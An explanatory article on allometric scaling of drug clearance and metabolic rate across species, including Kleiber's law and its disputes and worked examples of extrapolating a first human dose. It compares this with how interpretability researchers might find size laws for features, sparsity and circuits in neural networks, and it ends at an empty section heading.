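# Allometric scaling of drugs across body size, and whether the inner workings of neural networks follow similar size laws

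## Body size, drug clearance and the parts of a neural network

Allometric scaling means predicting a biological quantity from body size with a power law. Before anyone has taken a new drug, pharmacologists use this method to estimate how quickly people will remove the drug from their blood. They give the drug to mice, rats, dogs or monkeys, measure how fast each species removes it, fit a curve to the measurements and extend the curve to the weight of an adult human. The result helps them choose a first dose.

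Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, face a similar problem. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, much of the field's detailed work has been on small and mid-sized models, and inspecting components by hand becomes infeasible at 70 billion parameters and above. A typical study, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), examines GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards, and declines to claim that its findings carry over unchanged to larger or newer models. Most researchers expect large networks to be harder to interpret, but they have rarely tested that expectation under controlled conditions, as Venkatesh (2026) points out in *Architecture, Not Scale*.

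In both fields, researchers measure small systems to inform decisions about large ones. Pharmacologists have decades of practice at this kind of extrapolation and a long record of wrong predictions to learn from, while interpretability researchers have neither. No published work appears to apply pharmacological allometry to the inside of a network, so the comparison is an argument that still needs testing.

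### The power law and its straight line

Mahmood (1999), in *Allometric Issues in Drug Development*, writes the allometric law as

Y = aW^b

where W is body weight and Y is the quantity of interest. The exponent b sets how fast Y grows with size: doubling the weight multiplies Y by 2^b. If b = 1, Y doubles too, and biologists call the relationship isometric. If b = 0.75, Y rises by a factor of only 1.68. A negative b means that Y shrinks as animals get bigger. The coefficient a is the value of Y at W = 1, so it gives the clearance of a 1 kg animal if W is in kilograms and Y is clearance (roughly, the volume of plasma that the body frees of drug each minute).

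Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log Y = log a + b log W

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is b, and its height where log W = 0 is log a. On axes marked in logarithms, equal steps stand for equal multiplications, and that is how a 20 g mouse and a 70 kg human fit on the same sheet of paper. It also means that anyone who can fit a straight line can fit a power law.

Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, work through an invented drug with clearance data from four species. Their fitted line has a slope of 0.603 and a log₁₀ intercept of 0.931, so a is about 8.5 mL/min, and the predicted clearance for a 70 kg human is about 110 mL/min. The line accounts for about 94% of the variation in log clearance among the animals (R² = 0.939). Yet the 95% prediction interval for the human runs from roughly 6 to 1,970 mL/min, because there are only four data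 points and the human is much larger than any of the animals. A close fit to small animals is therefore weak evidence about a large one, and the same would hold for predicting large networks from small ones.

Now take a single species and fix the exponent in advance. The coefficient cancels, leaving

Y(human) = Y(mouse) × (W(human) / W(mouse))^b

A 70 kg human weighs 3,500 times as much as a 0.02 kg mouse. With b = 0.75, the conventional value for clearance, the human's clearance is about 455 times the mouse's. With b = 0.67, the value expected if clearance scales with body surface area, it is about 237 times the mouse's. Clearance per kilogram is therefore lower in the human, at about one-eighth of the mouse's value in the first calculation and one-fifteenth in the second. A person who took the mouse's dose per kilogram every day would eventually have average drug levels about 8 or 15 times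 as high as the mouse's.

The difference between exponents of 0.75 and 0.67 is trivial when weight only doubles, since the two give answers about 6% apart. Over a 3,500-fold range of weight, the answers differ by almost a factor of two.

Researchers routinely scale clearance this way. *Translational modeling-based evidence for enhanced efficacy of standard-of-care drugs*, a modelling study of lung cancer treatment, uses the same two body weights and an exponent of 0.75 to estimate human clearance from mouse data. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling*, a review of dosing for children, describes the 70 kg human as a pragmatic standard that makes studies comparable, since real adult weights vary with sex, population and region.

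### Clearance, volume of distribution and half-life

Clearance is the volume of blood or plasma that the body frees of a drug per unit of time. The clearances of different organs add up. In an example from StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, the kidneys clear 20 mL of plasma per minute and the liver 5 mL, for a total of 25 mL/min. The amount of drug removed is proportional to its concentration. At 2 mg per litre, the body in this example removes 0.05 mg a minute. Pharmacologists want to predict clearance mainly because it determines the dosing rate needed to keep the concentration steady. Doses have to replace the drug that leaves, so the dosing rate equals clearance times the target concentration, here about 72 mg a day if all of the drug reaches the blood.

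StatPearls' *Volume of Distribution* (2026) defines the volume of distribution as the ratio of the total amount of drug in the body to its concentration in plasma. If the body contains 100 mg of a drug and the plasma concentration is 2 mg per litre, the volume is 50 litres. An adult has only about 3 litres of plasma, so this hypothetical volume indicates that most of the drug has moved into other tissues.

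Half-life is the time in which the concentration falls by half. It follows from the other two quantities, by a formula that StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs* (2025) gives as

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution / clearance

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that the body removes a constant fraction of the drug per hour, which holds for most medicines. For the invented drug above, with 50 litres and 25 mL/min (1.5 litres an hour), the half-life is about 23 hours.

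Because half-life is a ratio, its exponent is a difference. If volume grows as W^1 and clearance as W^0.75, half-life grows as W^0.25. A drug with a half-life of one hour in a mouse should then last nearly eight hours in a human. These three exponents are the usual defaults, and real drugs scatter widely around them:

| Quantity | Usual exponent | Rise from mouse to human | Exponents that Mahmood reports |
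|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.75 | 455-fold | 0.35 to 1.39, mean 0.78 |
| Volume of distribution | 1 | 3,500-fold | mostly near 1, but 0.58 to 0.86 for four named drugs |
| Half-life | 0.25 | 7.7-fold | −0.07 to 0.55, mean 0.19 |

The average exponent for clearance is close to 0.75, but the extremes give very different results in the mouse-to-human formula. The lowest exponent, 0.35, gives a 17-fold rise in clearance, while the highest, 1.39, gives a rise of about 84,000-fold. Mahmood therefore warns against using a fixed 0.75 when data from several species exist, and adds that even for a single drug the exponent depends on which species are included in the fit.

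### Parameters, activations and features

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those steps. One parameter might be the 0.3 by which the network multiplies one internal value before adding it to another. Training automatically adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the training data. A network's size usually means its number of parameters.

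An activation is the value that one unit, or neuron, takes in response to a particular input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every sentence. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations of d neurons as a single point in a d-dimensional space, and most interpretability terms refer to that space.

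A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually treat each feature as a direction in activation space, so the text is more French when the point lies further along the French direction. The standard example comes from networks that turn words into vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

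No definition of a feature is fully satisfactory. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It also makes counting features as a function of network size awkward, because the definition already depends on size.

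### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart. Some colours then become ambiguous, because a dark red and a medium salmon pink land on the same point. If each colour may mix at most two of the three primaries, salmon is excluded and every remaining colour has its own point.

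Overlap between features, called interference, does little harm when the features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features on a single number line, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

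A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle such mixtures. It takes in the original network's activations and learns to reconstruct them. Its middle layer has many more units than the layer under study, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its data through a narrow middle layer. Training allows only a few of the units in the wide layer to be active at once. This layer is called a dictionary, and each of its units is called a latent. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a researcher might train a dictionary of 16,000 latents and find 30 active on a French sentence about a dog, including one that responds almost only to French.

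Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so the number of latents in it can't be taken as the number of features in the model, even though some researchers use the two words interchangeably. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, with totals that varied a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million units. These dictionaries were cross-layer transcoders, which imitate part of the network's computation and are closely related to sparse autoencoders.

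### Circuits and scaling laws

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The best-known example completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping together, and John handed an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, researchers traced this ability to a limited set of attention heads, the components that move information from one word position to another. Some of these heads copy a name to the end of the sentence and others inhibit the wrong name.

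The size of a circuit depends on what one counts and where one stops. One approach is to add components until the circuit alone reproduces most of the full network's behaviour on the task (a property called faithfulness). Venkatesh instead removes heads, starting with those whose loss does the most damage, until the model has lost 80% of its performance. In a model with 160 million parameters, this took five removals on the Mary-and-John task. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs of active dictionary units, which often contain hundreds of nodes for a single prompt even after pruning. Both counts are legitimate circuit sizes, but they should not be fitted with the same scaling line because they count different components and use different stopping rules.

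A neural scaling law is a power law that relates a network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, to its number of parameters, its amount of training data or the computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the law for parameters as L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N_c and α are fitted constants. On log-log axes this is again a straight line, with slope −α. If α were 0.1, ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth. Such laws can be accurate well beyond the fitted range. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* records a forecast, registered in advance, that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model. But loss measures only a network's output, so forecasting it doesn't show what the parts inside are doing.

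### What a size law for the parts would offer

Three internal quantities might follow a law of this kind: the number of features a network represents, their sparsity (how few of them are active on any one input), and the size of the circuit that performs a given task. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a layer as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. They do not say how those gaps change as networks grow, which is what an exponent would express.

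If feature counts in a series of small networks scaled with parameter count to the power of 0.75, a network 1,000 times larger would be expected to have about 178 times as many features, and features per parameter would fall nearly sixfold. A laboratory could use this law to choose a dictionary size before training and to estimate how many features a smaller dictionary would miss. A law for sparsity would let researchers forecast how often features collide, and therefore how far to trust a reading of any one feature. For circuit size, an exponent of zero would be best, because a task that needs five heads in a small network would still need about five in a huge one. An exponent near 1 would make it impractical to analyze the largest models by hand. A network that fell far from the line would be worth examining more closely, as an outlying species is in a drug study.

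Pharmacologists can usually scale by body weight alone, but a network has a parameter count, a width, a depth and a training budget, and the exponent depends on which one is used. At fixed depth, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of width, so a quantity proportional to width has an exponent of only about 0.5 against parameter count.

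## Why metabolic rate rises more slowly than body weight

Pharmacologists took the exponent of 0.75 for clearance from physiology, where it describes how fast animals of different sizes use energy. The liver and kidneys remove most drugs, and both act on blood pumped by the heart, so it seemed reasonable to expect clearance to scale the same way as metabolic rate. The case for using 0.75 for a drug therefore depends partly on how well it describes energy use. After decades of debate, physiologists still disagree about both the number and its cause.

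Most of the argument is about basal metabolic rate, the power an animal produces while resting, fasting and neither too hot nor too cold. For an average man this is about 80 watts. Nobody disputes that larger animals use less energy per gram. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (Harrison, Biewener and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a gram of a 10 kg mammal uses about 12% as much energy at rest as a gram of a 10 g mammal.

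### Heat loss and the exponent of 2/3

The oldest explanation is geometric. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its skin area rises fourfold and its weight eightfold, so area grows as the 2/3 power of weight. A warm-blooded animal at a steady temperature has to lose heat as fast as it makes it. If every square metre of skin loses heat at the same rate, heat production must also grow as the 2/3 power of weight.

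*On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* traces this idea to Sarrus and Rameaux in 1839 and credits the first real test to Max Rubner, who measured dogs of different sizes in 1883. Physiologists came to call the idea the surface law. In a widely reprinted table from 1901, the heat production of all animals was close to 1,000 kilocalories a day per square metre of skin.

The weak point is the assumption about heat loss. Animals control how much heat they lose by changing posture, fluffing up fur or feathers, adjusting blood flow to the skin, sweating and panting (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004, *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*). Cold-blooded animals, plants and single-celled organisms don't keep themselves warm, yet their metabolic rates also rise more slowly than their weight.

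### Kleiber's 13 data points

The surface law predicts that animals of all sizes produce the same amount of heat per square metre of body surface. Kleiber's *Body Size and Metabolism* (1932) tested this against 13 averages from recent experiments. The averages covered only eight species, from a 150 g ring dove to a 679 kg steer, with some species split into groups such as men and women. The six heaviest groups averaged 1,182 kilocalories a day per square metre, while the six lightest averaged 670.

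Kleiber then divided each group's heat production by its weight raised to various powers, to find the power that made the 13 results most alike.

| Heat production divided by | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Skin area | 34% |
| W^(2/3) | 24% |
| W^0.70 | 14% |
| W^0.74 | 7.6% |
| W^0.75 | 8.1% |
| W^0.80 | 22% |
| W | 80% |

The best-fitting power was 0.74, or 0.73 without the cattle and sheep. Kleiber wrote that the data were too few and too mixed to decide which power between 2/3 and 3/4 was right. One difficulty was that a steer takes much longer to digest a meal than a hen or a rat, so a day without food doesn't put them in the same state.

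According to *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, a 2020 review, the exponent 3/4 began as a rounded description of data that made slide-rule calculations easier, and people treated it as a law of biology only later. Samuel Brody, working independently of Kleiber at about the same time, obtained 0.73. By the 1980s most physiologists accepted the 3/4 exponent, known as Kleiber's law, but nobody had a general explanation for it.

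### A branching network that gives 3/4

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed that the exponent comes from the geometry of the blood vessels. Cells can burn fuel only as fast as the vessels supply it, and the geometry limits how that supply can grow with body size. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) sets out the full argument and its eight assumptions.

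The model describes the arteries as a regular tree. The aorta splits into n vessels, each of those splits into n more, and so on through N branchings until the blood reaches the capillaries, so there are n^N capillaries. For a human, the model uses n = 2 and N = 34, which gives about 17 billion capillaries.

The lengths of the vessels follow from the need to reach every part of the body. A vessel of length l supplies a region roughly l across, with a volume of roughly l³. At each level of the tree these regions have to add up to the same total volume. When one vessel splits into n, each daughter vessel therefore serves a region 1/n as large, and the ratio of its length to its parent's is

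n^(−1/3)

or about 0.79 when n = 2.

The radii follow from the heartbeat. Blood leaves the heart in pulses, and part of each pulse will bounce back from a junction, wasting some of the heart's work, unless the daughter vessels together have the same cross-sectional area as their parent. Area depends on the square of the radius, so the ratio of a daughter's radius to its parent's is

n^(−1/2)

or about 0.71 when n = 2.

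These two ratios determine how much blood each level holds. The volume of a vessel is proportional to its length times the square of its radius. One step down the tree multiplies the number of vessels by n, the squared radius by n^(−1) and the length by n^(−1/3), so the total blood volume changes by a factor of n^(−1/3). Each level therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the one below it, or 26% more when n = 2. The aorta, N levels above the capillaries, holds n^(N/3) times as much as all the capillaries together. Since n^N is the number of capillaries, N_cap, that factor equals N_cap^(1/3).

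The largest vessels dominate the total, because the volumes form a geometric series. All capillaries have the same volume, so

blood volume ∝ N_cap × N_cap^(1/3) = N_cap^(4/3)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The model assumes that capillaries are identical in every mammal and deliver oxygen at the same rate, which makes the metabolic rate B proportional to N_cap. It also holds that blood volume is proportional to body weight, a result that its authors derived from the assumption that evolution has minimized the energy spent on pumping. Then W ∝ B^(4/3), or

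B ∝ W^(3/4)

An animal 16 times as heavy has 16 times as much blood but only 8 times as many capillaries, because a larger share of its blood is in the long vessels that lead to them. The 3 in the exponent 3/4 is the number of dimensions of space. In a flat organism, the length ratio would be n^(−1/2), and the same derivation would give an exponent of 2/3.

The model drew heavy criticism. In 2004, Kozłowski and Konarzewski called it mathematically incorrect and biologically unjustified, and Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread it. Another common complaint was that the model could only produce an exponent of 3/4. Savage, Deeds and Fontana showed that this is wrong, but their correction created a different problem for the model.

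### Pulsing flow and viscous flow

The derivation above treats every vessel like an artery near the heart. But blood has to slow down before it reaches the capillaries so that oxygen has time to pass into the tissues, and it can't slow down if the total cross-sectional area stays constant. In narrow vessels, friction with the walls also damps the pulse until the flow is smooth. The radius ratio that minimizes the energy needed to pump blood through these vessels is n^(−1/3), so the total area increases at each branching and the blood slows.

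With that ratio, each step down the tree multiplies the volume of blood by n × n^(−2/3) × n^(−1/3), which is 1, so every level holds the same amount. If an animal had only vessels of this kind, its blood volume would grow almost in proportion to its number of capillaries, and its metabolic rate almost in proportion to its weight.

The model puts the change from pulsing to viscous flow at a vessel radius of about 1 mm. Because capillaries are the same size in all mammals, this point is always the same number of branchings above them, namely 24 when n = 2. A shrew has hardly any branchings above it, while a whale has many:

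| Animal | Branchings from aorta to capillaries | Of these, with pulsing flow | Share of arterial blood in viscous vessels | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrew | 25 | 1 | 91% | 0.93 |
| Human | 34 | 10 | 35% | 0.81 |
| Largest whale | about 46 | about 22 | 3% | 0.75 |

Savage, Deeds and Fontana give the branchings for the shrew and the human. The other values in the table follow from their equations, taking the whale to be about 100 million times as heavy as the shrew. The local exponent is the slope of the log-log curve at each animal's size.

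In full, the relationship between weight and metabolic rate has two terms:

W = c₀B + c₁B^(4/3)

where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. The viscous vessels account for most of the first term and the pulsing vessels for the second. The first matters most in small animals and the second in large ones, so the exponent falls towards 3/4 as animals get bigger and would reach it exactly only in an infinitely large one.

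To find out what exponent a biologist would measure, Savage, Deeds and Fontana generated artificial mammals across the full range of sizes and fitted a single straight line to them. The slope was 0.81, which lies outside the 95% confidence interval of every measured exponent they knew of for basal metabolism in mammals. Straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the artificial data even though the data came from a curve, so a change of mechanism can easily escape notice.

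The three researchers tried to fix the model in several ways. Spreading the change from pulsing to viscous flow over 12 or 24 levels of the tree made little difference. Letting vessels split into three, four or five near the capillaries, as some anatomical measurements suggest, lowered the exponent but never as far as 3/4. They still thought an explanation should be sought in vascular networks, but concluded that at least some of the model's detailed assumptions had to change.

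### The case for 2/3 and the reply

Other researchers questioned whether the 3/4 law holds. White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, analysed 619 species from 19 orders of mammals. After allowing for differences in body temperature, digestive state and ancestry, they found an exponent of 2/3 and no support for 3/4.

White and Seymour adjusted for body temperature because it rises slightly with size in mammals. Warmer bodies burn fuel faster, so temperature accounts for part of the apparent effect of size. They also left out groups that may never have met the conditions for a basal measurement, including cattle and their relatives, kangaroos, rabbits and shrews. Kleiber had raised the same doubt about steers 70 years earlier.

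Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, a group that included West, Brown and Enquist, replied with a dataset of 626 species. A line fitted to all of them had a slope of 0.712, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.699 to 0.724, which excludes both 2/3 and 3/4. But 477 of the species weighed less than 1 kg, so small animals largely determined the slope. The group therefore sorted the species into 52 narrow weight classes, averaged each class and fitted a line to the averages. That line had a slope of 0.737, with an interval from 0.711 to 0.762, which includes 3/4 and excludes 2/3.

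They also objected to White and Seymour's adjustments. They calculated that the temperature correction changes the exponent by only 0.02, a quarter of the gap between 2/3 and 3/4. Leaving out whole groups removed most of the largest and smallest mammals, which are the most informative for measuring an effect of size. The evidence also extends beyond basal metabolism. The energy use of free-living mammals had an exponent of 0.749, and their heart rates fell with an exponent of −0.251, almost exactly the −1/4 that the network model predicts. Energy use during hard exercise was an exception, with an exponent of 0.828.

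Savage, Gillooly and colleagues had a good point about size range, but their own result also depends on how the data are weighted. Counting every species equally gives a slope of 0.712, while counting every weight class equally gives 0.737. If the points lay along a straight line, reweighting them should barely change the slope. Its increase when large animals counted for more suggests that the line bends.

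### A curve instead of a line

In 2010 Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, tested for a bend directly. They used basal metabolic rates for 637 mammal species, leaving only the orca out of the fit, and added a squared term to the equation:

log₁₀ B = −1.508 + 0.540 x + 0.0322 x²

where B is in watts and x is log₁₀ of the weight in grams. The squared term raised the share of variation explained from 95.8% to 96.1%. An improvement of 0.3 percentage points looks negligible, but the probability of a squared term this large arising by chance was about one in a billion. The straight line also did badly at both ends of the size range. The curve gave good predictions for the orca and the Asian elephant, although neither was in the data used to fit it.

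For the 447 species with known body temperatures, the local exponent rose from 0.57 in the smallest mammals to 0.87 in the largest. This curvature explains much of the old dispute. A straight line fitted to curved data takes roughly the slope of the curve at the sample's average size, so datasets with few large mammals gave exponents near 2/3 and those with more gave exponents near 3/4. Kolokotrones and colleagues could predict previously published exponents from the distribution of body weights in each dataset. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, had already found the same upward bend in two earlier collections of 391 and 619 species.

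Because the fitted curve bends, extrapolating from small animals can be misleading. Between a 20 g mouse and a 70 kg human, the curve's slope averages 0.74, which puts the human's metabolic rate at about 412 times the mouse's, close to the 455 times that a fixed exponent of 0.75 would give. Between the mouse and a 250 g rat, however, the slope averages only 0.66. A researcher who measured only mice and rats and extended their line to a human would predict a 217-fold rise, about half the curve's figure. An exponent of 0.75 works fairly well from mouse to human mainly because the steeper and shallower parts of the curve average out to something close to it.

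The measured curve also bends the opposite way from the network model's, because its local exponent rises with size while the model's falls, from 0.93 in a shrew to 0.75 in a whale. In 2004, Savage, Gillooly and colleagues argued that the unusual metabolic rates of very small mammals supported the model. Those animals burn more energy than a 3/4 law predicts, but the 2008 analysis, also led by Savage, showed that the model implies they should burn less.

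The mismatch may arise from which quantity is treated as a sum. In the network model, body weight is the sum of two terms that grow at different rates with metabolic rate, so the exponent falls as animals get bigger. If metabolic rate is instead a sum of terms that grow at different rates with body weight, the exponent rises, because the fastest-growing term makes up most of the total in large animals. Painter's explanation is of this second type, since it adds up the energy used by different tissues, such as muscle, which grows roughly in proportion to the body, and brain, which does not.

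Kolokotrones and colleagues tried to make the network model fit by moving the point where blood flow changes from pulsing to viscous. If the change comes at a fixed fraction of the way from the heart to the capillaries, rather than a fixed number of branchings above the capillaries, the model's curve bends in the right direction and fits almost as well as the one with the squared term. But they chose this version because it might fit, and left open whether the physics of blood flow would produce it. They also noted that their curve reaches a local exponent of 1 at about 100 tonnes, roughly the weight of a blue whale, and wondered whether metabolism limits how big an animal can get. This is speculation, because there are few measurements of very large mammals to support the top end of the curve.

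### The dispute in 2026

Researchers have not agreed on an explanation since then. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, a review published in March 2026, still lists the bend in the wrong direction as a discrepancy between the network model and the data. It also describes a rival network theory from 1999, by Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo, which obtains 3/4 by minimizing the volume of blood needed to supply the body from a central source. Later theories allow a range of exponents. *An explanation of the relationship between mass, metabolic rate and characteristic length* lists a network theory that allows any exponent from 2/3 to 3/4, and another hypothesis that allows any from 2/3 to 1, depending on whether surface area or volume constrains the animal more.

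New derivations of an exact 3/4 exponent continue to appear. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (April 2026) derives an exponent of d/(d+1) for a pulsing network in d dimensions and describes 3/4 as an inevitable consequence of wave physics in three dimensions. Such a result could be correct for an idealized network and still not explain metabolic scaling in mammals, whose measured exponent is not constant.

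There may be no single cause. Harrison and colleagues, 15 researchers with competing theories who wrote a joint paper to find common ground, called the evolutionary explanation highly controversial. They noted that the exponent differs between groups of animals and is close to 1 in fish. Ant colonies are hard to explain with any theory based on blood vessels. Larger colonies use less energy per gram of ant, even though the ants share no circulation and, in the laboratory, each ant has as much food and oxygen in a large colony as in a small one.

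The group was more confident about the physiological differences between small and large animals. Larger species have less brain, liver and kidney for their weight, and these tissues use a lot of energy at rest. The cell membranes of larger species also leak ions more slowly, so their cells use less energy pumping the ions back. Their proportionally smaller livers and kidneys give a more direct reason to expect drug clearance per kilogram to fall with size than any theory of blood vessels does. But clearance also depends on which enzymes break the drug down and how tightly it binds to proteins in the blood, and neither necessarily follows body weight.

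## Predicting human clearance and a first human dose from animals

Exponents for clearance differ so much between drugs that pharmacologists usually estimate one for each drug from its own animal data. They inject an animal with the drug, take blood samples over the next day or so, and plot the drug's concentration in plasma against time. The area under that curve measures the animal's total exposure to the drug. Dividing the dose by the area gives the clearance, because an animal that removes a drug quickly has little exposure to it.

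### Fitting a line through four species

Pharmacologists usually repeat this measurement in three or four species. They then fit the log-log line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points, and read off its value at 70 kg.

Mallillin and colleagues used these figures for their invented drug, whose fitted line has a slope of 0.603:

| Species | Weight (kg) | Measured clearance (mL/min) | Clearance on the fitted line (mL/min) |
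|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Rat | 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.7 |
| Monkey | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Dog | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| Human | 70 | unknown | 110 |

### Why a close fit leaves so much uncertainty

The line's R² of 0.939 doesn't guarantee a close fit to each species, because R² only compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the data. Clearance in this example is 57 times as high in the dog as in the mouse. With a spread that wide, R² can be close to 1 even when a species' clearance typically differs from the line by a factor of 1.7.

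A prediction interval is more informative, because it estimates where a new measurement is likely to fall. On the log scale, it extends on either side of the prediction by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the scatter around the line (0.226 in log units), n is the number of species, x₀ is the log weight of a human and x̄ is the average log weight of the animals. The last term under the root grows as x₀ gets further from x̄. In this example x̄ corresponds to a weight of about 750 g, and a human is more than 90 times as heavy. The three terms under the root are 1, 0.25 and 0.89.

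The multiplier t depends on how many data points remain after fitting the line. Estimating the slope and intercept uses up two of the four points, which leaves two for estimating the scatter. For a 95% interval, t is then 4.30, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. Multiplying everything together gives 1.42 log units, or a factor of about 26 in each direction.

The interval therefore runs from about 4 to 2,900 mL/min. Mallillin and colleagues reported a narrower one, from 6 to 1,970, but their four data points give the wider one. Most of the width comes from having so few species. If pharmacologists knew the true amount of scatter, they could use 1.96 as the multiplier, and the interval would shrink to about 25 to 490 mL/min.

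The regression doesn't include the limit set by liver blood flow, which is roughly 1,500 mL/min in an adult. The liver can't clear more blood than flows through it, so the top of such an interval is implausible for a drug that only the liver removes.

Another check is to leave out one species at a time and fit the line again:

| Species left out | Exponent | Predicted human clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|
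| None | 0.60 | 110 |
| Mouse | 0.44 | 70 |
| Rat | 0.64 | 108 |
| Monkey | 0.66 | 169 |
| Dog | 0.56 | 85 |

The rat is furthest from the line, but removing it hardly changes the prediction because it is near the middle of the weight range, where a point has little effect on the slope. The mouse is much closer to the line but is alone at one end of the range, so removing it cuts the prediction by more than a third.

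Leaving out a species can also show which animal is unusual. *Species Differences in Metabolism of Soluble Epoxide Hydrolase Inhibitor, EC1728* compares clearance of an experimental drug in mice, cats, dogs and horses. Cats cleared it much faster than dogs. The line fitted to all four species had an R² of only 0.51. Leaving out the cats barely raised it, to 0.54, but leaving out the dogs raised it to 0.99. The likelier explanation is therefore that dogs are unusually slow to remove this drug, not that cats are unusually fast. However, an R² of 0.99 from three points is weak evidence that the line is right.

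### A prediction that researchers could check

*Population Pharmacokinetics and Extrapolation of NP-011 from Animal to Humans* (Lee, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared an allometric prediction for NP-011, an experimental protein drug for liver scarring, with results from a human trial. The animal data came from 120 mice, 12 rats and 12 monkeys. Rats cleared more of the drug per kilogram than mice did, the reverse of what allometry predicts, while monkeys cleared far less than either.

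The fitted exponent was 0.703, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.69 to 4.10. The interval is so wide partly because fitting a line to three species leaves only one degree of freedom, which raises the t multiplier to 12.7. Leaving out one species at a time gave exponents from 0.25 to 1.18, so on these statistics alone, the prediction looks too uncertain to be useful.

The prediction was fairly good. The line predicted a human clearance of 3.80 litres an hour. In 30 healthy volunteers given single doses, the predicted median exposures were 1.6 to 2.0 times the observed ones, so people cleared the drug nearly twice as fast as expected. Many pharmacologists accept an error of up to twofold in this kind of prediction.

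The simulated range of concentrations was much less accurate than the central prediction, which was tolerable. Lee and colleagues simulated an interval that should have contained about 90% of the volunteers' measurements, but it contained 17% (21 of 123). The interval allowed for some differences between people but not for uncertainty in the exponent. A drug developer who relied on it would have been far too confident.

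### Exponents for 115 drugs

One success can't show how reliable the method is. In *Allometric scaling of xenobiotic clearance*, Hu and Hayton (2001) collected published clearance data for 115 drugs and other foreign substances, each measured in at least three species. They found no correlation between log clearance and log weight for 24 of them, about a fifth.

For the other 91, the exponents averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.16 and a range from 0.29 to 1.2. A human weighs 3,500 times as much as a mouse, so a change of 0.16 in the exponent changes the clearance predicted from mouse data by a factor of 3.7. The average also leaves out the 24 substances for which the method worked worst.

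Hu and Hayton then asked how much of this variation was real. They simulated drugs that all had a true exponent of 0.75, with random error in the clearance measured in each of a few species. The error alone could produce as wide a range of exponents as they had observed. This fits the worked example, where the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.14 to 1.07. Four species are too few to distinguish an unusual drug from an ordinary one with noisy data.

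Pooling the data reduces the noise. Hu and Hayton adjusted the 91 substances to a common height on the graph and fitted all 460 clearance values together. The exponent was 0.74, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.76, which excludes 0.67. But the 21 substances that animals remove mainly through the kidneys had an exponent of 0.65, significantly different from 0.75. So at least some of the variation in exponents is real and depends on how the body removes the drug.

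These results partly support fixing the exponent in advance, which Mahmood opposes when data from several species exist. A fixed exponent will be wrong for drugs whose true exponent differs from the average. But when the exponent is fitted to only three or four species, one measurement can tilt the line by chance, and the resulting error can easily be larger.

Fixing the exponent also lets researchers scale from a single species, but the estimate then depends heavily on which species they use. With an exponent of 0.67, the worked example gives a human clearance of 88 mL/min from the monkey, 143 from the mouse, 147 from the dog and 273 from the rat. *Prediction of human drug clearance using a single-species, fixed-exponent allometric approach* (2009) found that monkeys gave the best predictions with this exponent, followed by rats and then dogs. Monkeys are more closely related to humans than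 the other species are, and a human weighs only 14 times as much as a 5 kg monkey.

Some researchers use both methods. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Predict Human Pharmacokinetics*, a 2026 study of an experimental cancer drug, fits a line through mouse, rat and monkey data and separately scales the monkey's clearance with an exponent of 0.75. The new drug is a modified form of mithramycin, an older drug already given to people, so the study first tests its prediction methods on mithramycin to see which best matches the human data.

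### The rule of exponents

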